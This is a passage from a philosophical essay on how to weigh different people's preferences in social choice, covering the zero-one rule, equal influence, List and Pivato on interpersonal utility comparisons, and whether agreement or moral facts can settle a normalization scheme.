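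A defender might also say that the zero-one rule makes no comparisons between people, and so takes no side. Dhillon and Mertens thought that their theorem disproved the common view that social choice needs such comparisons. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts that the rule doesn't assume comparable units but denies that it avoids comparing people. For example, the pool is two thirds of the way up Ann's scale and halfway up Bob's. These fractions are ratios of utility differences, so they stay the same whichever utility functions one starts from, and one can compare them without assuming anything about units. Arrow's independence condition excludes such comparisons, and Arrow later recognized that dropping it allows them. Baccelli concludes that the common view still holds if "comparisons" is taken broadly enough to include these.

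This seems right, and it counts against the claim to neutrality. Ann's preferences put the pool two thirds of the way up her scale, but they don't establish that two thirds of her scale should count as much as two thirds of Bob's. Dividing a gap in utility by any scale in the family above also gives a number that doesn't depend on which utility function we start with, so we can cite facts of this kind in support of every scheme.

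### Equal influence

The principle of equal say seems more neutral because it doesn't require judging anyone's preferences or measuring anyone's well-being. People who disagree about how much each other's interests matter might still accept that they should all have the same influence. One person, one vote has a similar appeal, and few people think it depends on a theory of who would gain most from winning.

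But equal influence can be measured in more than one way. Equalizing each person's chance of tipping a decision can give very different weights from equalizing their expected benefit, as it did for Carol and Dan. A lottery in which each person has the same chance of deciding alone would also give everyone equal influence, and it needs no common scale.

It is also unclear why people should have equal influence. Argenziano and Gilboa describe an old man carrying a heavy bag while an athletic youngster strolls beside him. If the only question is which of them carries the bag, and each would prefer the other to do it, any scheme that gives them equal influence over that decision produces a tie. They expect most people to think that the youngster should offer, because carrying the bag is no big deal for someone so fit. A broad scale might lead to the same conclusion, but the old man's greater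 difficulty counts only if carrying the bag takes up a larger share of his scale than of the youngster's.

Equal influence may be the right ideal for strangers who can't verify each other's needs, but not for people who can see who is struggling. Though reasonable, this view is itself a judgment about whose interests should count for how much, and when.

Before the town can give everyone equal influence over the park, somebody also has to decide whether "everyone" includes children, commuters and people who will move there in ten years. Anyone left out has a weight of zero. This decision can't be made with a formula for scaling utilities, because the formula applies only to the people already included.

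### Facts about other minds

A more direct defence is that some comparisons between people are true, and a good scheme should reflect them. We make such comparisons all the time, as when we see one child shrug off a broken toy while another is inconsolable, and judge which of them minded more.

The economist William Stanley Jevons thought that no such view could be tested. One person might feel everything a thousand times as strongly as another, and if the ratio was the same for every feeling, nobody could discover the difference. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind," Jevons wrote. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that introspection doesn't let one person measure what goes on in another's mind, and so gives no way to compare their satisfactions. Many economists concluded that such comparisons have no place in economics.

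In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) accepts most of Jevons's argument but not this conclusion. List distinguishes whether evidence determines interpersonal comparisons from whether such comparisons are possible. Evidence determines a claim if the claim follows logically from it. People's choices, even choices between gambles, don't determine comparisons in this sense.

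Even brain scans, combined with people's choices, don't determine how much one person has at stake compared with another. Suppose a scanner measures how strongly people respond to a switch between options. Ann's response to switching from the library to a 40% chance of the park and a 60% chance of the library is as strong as Bob's response to switching from the park to the library. If equal responses mean equal gains, then 40% of the gap between Ann's utilities for the park and the library equals Bob's whole gap, so Ann has 2.5 times as much at stake. But the same choices and scans are also consistent with Ann's brain responding twice as strongly as Bob's to each unit of utility, in which case she has only 1.25 times as much at stake.

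So the comparison requires assuming that utility produces the observable response in the same way in everyone. List distinguishes several attitudes to this assumption. A realist holds that it is true, perhaps because utility is, or always accompanies, some physical state. Harsanyi defended it as good scientific method, arguing that if two people behave alike, there is no reason to posit an unobservable difference between them. A sceptic replies that this gives no reason to assume they are the same rather than assume nothing.

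Harsanyi's argument is strongest when two people are alike in every observable way, but such people have the same preferences, so every scheme in the family above already gives them the same weight. The schemes disagree about people with different preferences. To compare them, Harsanyi needs the stronger assumption that one rule connects feelings to behaviour in everybody. That may well be roughly true within one species, but it is much harder to believe that it holds exactly enough to choose between, say, normalizing by the range and by the standard deviation.

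List also describes a way to compare people's gains with no evidence beyond their choices. The method picks two states, such as deprivation and having plenty, and stipulates that moving from the first to the second is the same gain for everyone. Together with people's preferences between gambles, this determines how any two gains compare. List allows the two states to differ from person to person. If they are each person's own worst and best options, the stipulation becomes the zero-one rule. List calls the choice of states normative, and so doesn't claim to avoid value judgments.

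List's model is W. V. Quine's view of translation. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. Quine argued that no evidence about how people speak can show whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". People still translate successfully, because conventions and a preference for simplicity lead them to one scheme. List thinks that utility comparisons can work the same way, and that they aren't impossible just because evidence doesn't determine them.

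The parallel with translation is a good reply to the claim that comparisons are meaningless, but it helps less in choosing a scheme. Translators rarely have anything to gain from one reading of "Gavagai!" over another, and "rabbit" is already the established translation. Ann and Bob, however, have opposite interests in how their utilities compare, and there is no single established convention for comparing them.

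One could instead compare things that are easier to measure than utility, such as health, income or quality-adjusted life years. Pivato objects that somebody must then combine these into a single index and explain why the same index suits two people who want entirely different lives. Choosing the index therefore raises the same problem of deciding whose interests count for how much.

Even if a perfect measurement showed that Ann has 2.5 times as much at stake as Bob, this would favour the park only if we assume that equal gains count equally. Someone who gives priority to the worse off could accept the measurement and still side with Bob.

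### When rough comparisons are enough

The argument so far may have demanded too much precision. In 2009 Pivato gave the example of Zara, who is safe and healthy, as are her family and friends, and Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp with his family and friends. It is hard to deny that Zara is better off, although nobody could say by exactly how much. Many public decisions, such as whether to tax the very rich to help the destitute, may need only rough comparisons like this one.

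Pivato also argues that people must be able to make some comparisons of well-being between people. A person who remembers being happier at university than at school is comparing two states of mind with different tastes and beliefs. So is someone deciding whether to have therapy or take an addictive drug, since either may change what that person wants. If people can compare their own past and possible future selves, it would be odd if they could never compare themselves with anyone else. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) argues that a model with gaps in the comparisons fits people's intuitions about these cases. A gap can mean either that nobody knows the true comparison or that no true comparison exists.

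Using partial comparisons goes back to Sen's work around 1970. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, applies the idea to gains and losses. He starts with comparisons that seem clear, such as "curing Juan's fever is a bigger gain than giving Zara a second car", and collects every utility function that agrees with all of them. One policy is better than another if its total gain is larger under every function in the collection. If the functions disagree, the two policies are left unranked.

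For Ana and Ben, the Pareto principle alone excludes only options D and E. Suppose everyone also agrees that one of Ana's units is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 of Ben's. This rules out A, which is best only if the ratio is above 2, but leaves open the choice between B and C, which depends on whether the ratio is above 0.8. All six statistical rules gave ratios within the agreed limits, while both versions of marginal normalization gave ratios outside them. The rough comparison is therefore evidence against both versions as measures of what Ana and Ben have at stake, but it can't settle whether to normalize by the range or the standard deviation.

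Similarly, if a dollar is worth between 2 and 50 times as much to a poor person as to a rich one, taking 100 dollars from the rich person is an improvement as long as at least 50 reach the poor one. If only 40 arrive, the poor person's gain is equivalent to between 80 and 2,000 of the rich person's dollars. That could be less or more than the 100 lost, so the method can't determine whether the transfer is an improvement.

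Pivato proves that, under certain conditions, anyone who accepts a Pareto axiom and an anonymity axiom for changes must accept at least this cautious form of utilitarianism. The core of the reasoning can be shown with two people. Suppose a policy improves Ann's life by more than it worsens Bob's. Compare it with an imaginary swap in which one person moves from Bob's new, worse situation to his old one, and another moves the opposite way. The anonymity axiom implies that the swap is exactly as good as doing nothing. Ann gains more from the policy than the first person gains from the swap, and Bob loses exactly as much as the second person. The Pareto axiom therefore implies that the policy is at least as good as the swap, and so at least as good as doing nothing.

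Both axioms introduce the weights. Anonymity makes it irrelevant who is in which situation. The Pareto axiom is stronger than the usual one because it compares the sizes of people's gains and ignores how well off they were beforehand. Someone who thinks a gain matters more if it goes to a person in misery would reject this axiom. Rough comparisons of how well off people are can support quite different views about whose interests come first. In a 2009 paper, Pivato used them to develop both a cautious version of helping the worst off and a cautious version of utilitarianism.

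Rough comparison is still the most promising factual reply. It allows for what nobody knows, and in many of the most important cases the answer doesn't depend on that missing knowledge. A committee that has to choose between B and C needs more than rough comparison, and could use a normalization to decide within the limits that rough comparison sets.

### Choosing a scheme by agreement

If neither facts nor axioms pick out a scheme, adopting one by convention, as people adopt a side of the road to drive on, is still a collective choice. Ana and Ben know that range normalization leads to B and variance normalization to C. Suppose they also know that marginal normalization leads to A. Ana then prefers marginal normalization, Ben prefers variance normalization, and both rank range normalization second, so they disagree about the schemes just as they disagree about the options.

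People could vote on which scheme to use. In a town with sixty people like Ana and forty like Ben, a majority would choose marginal normalization and so get A, just as if they had voted for A directly. But a vote gives everyone the same weight however much they care, which is one of the answers to the weighting question that the schemes were meant to replace.

They could instead use one of the schemes to choose among all three. With the scale set from the three outcomes, range normalization selects B, and therefore itself. Marginal normalization also selects itself. Variance normalization gives Ana 0.95 times Ben's weight and selects B, and therefore range normalization. Since two competing schemes can both select themselves, self-selection does little to justify either.

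Bargaining over the scheme would favour whoever is better placed if the talks fail. In Harsanyi's alternative way of reaching agreement, which Karni and Weymark also discuss, an observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society and asks which rule would be best. The equal chances make the observer impartial by giving Ana and Ben equal weight, but the observer still has to judge whether it is better to be Ana with option B or Ben with option C.

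People are more likely to agree on a scheme when they choose it for many future decisions. Two flatmates may both expect to gain from a broad scale, as Ann and Bob did when they disagreed about a restaurant and a city. They can then agree to it without comparing their utilities.

Unanimity can't settle much more, though. Suppose the flatmates agree on the chances of each decision coming up, and compare two schemes, S and T, that each use fixed positive weights. If S gave one of them more expected utility than T and the other no less, S would have a higher expected total by T's weights. That is impossible, because T always picks the option with the highest total by those weights. So switching from one set of fixed weights to another either leaves both flatmates' expected utility unchanged or lowers it for at least one of them.

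Groups do adopt rules, so in practice the regress stops somewhere. A committee accepts some starting procedure without first voting on how to vote, and its members usually regard the result as binding. They have reason to if all of them took part freely and can reopen the question later. Someone who accepted a scheme when its effects were uncertain has less reason to complain about losing under it than someone who had no say. Agreement can give a scheme authority in this sense even if another would have been just as good.

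Agreement gives a scheme authority over the people who agreed to it. Employees who accept a scheme because they would otherwise lose their jobs have less reason to respect it, and people not yet born haven't accepted anything. A group could also freely agree on a scheme that treats some of its members badly. Their consent would be a reason to keep to the scheme but wouldn't show that the weights were right.

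### With and without moral facts

If there are no moral facts about how much people's interests count, it may seem that no normalization scheme is justified and that any choice is as good as another.

Even if there are no moral facts, the choice of scheme need not be arbitrary. Calling a scheme justified can mean that it fits the values a person would keep after thinking through their consequences. People can be wrong about this by their own standards. Someone might adopt the zero-one rule because it seems fair, then learn that a threat nobody would carry out can triple one person's range and change the decision, and conclude that the rule was never what they wanted. "Justified" can also mean that the people who live under a scheme could all reasonably accept it, or that it does a particular job well, such as discouraging lies. Under any of these meanings, two people who start from different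 values can still end up with different schemes, with no further argument that either must accept.

Suppose instead that there is a true answer to how much Ann should count against Bob. Sen and the defenders of the zero-one rule could all believe this and still disagree about what the answer is. The true weights might depend on need, what people deserve, or how strongly they really feel, and then no formula that uses preferences alone would be right in every case. Hausman argues that the zero-one rule would be correct if well-being were the satisfaction of preferences, but he rejects that view of well-being.

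Someone who believes there is a true answer but doesn't know it has to average over the possibilities, and the average depends on whose unit is held fixed, as with the human and the chicken. Suppose you think one of Ana's units is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 4 of Ben's. If you hold Ben's unit fixed, one of Ana's is worth 2.25 of his on average, and A wins. If you hold Ana's fixed, one of Ben's is worth 1.125 of hers on average, so one of hers is worth about 0.89 of his, and B wins.
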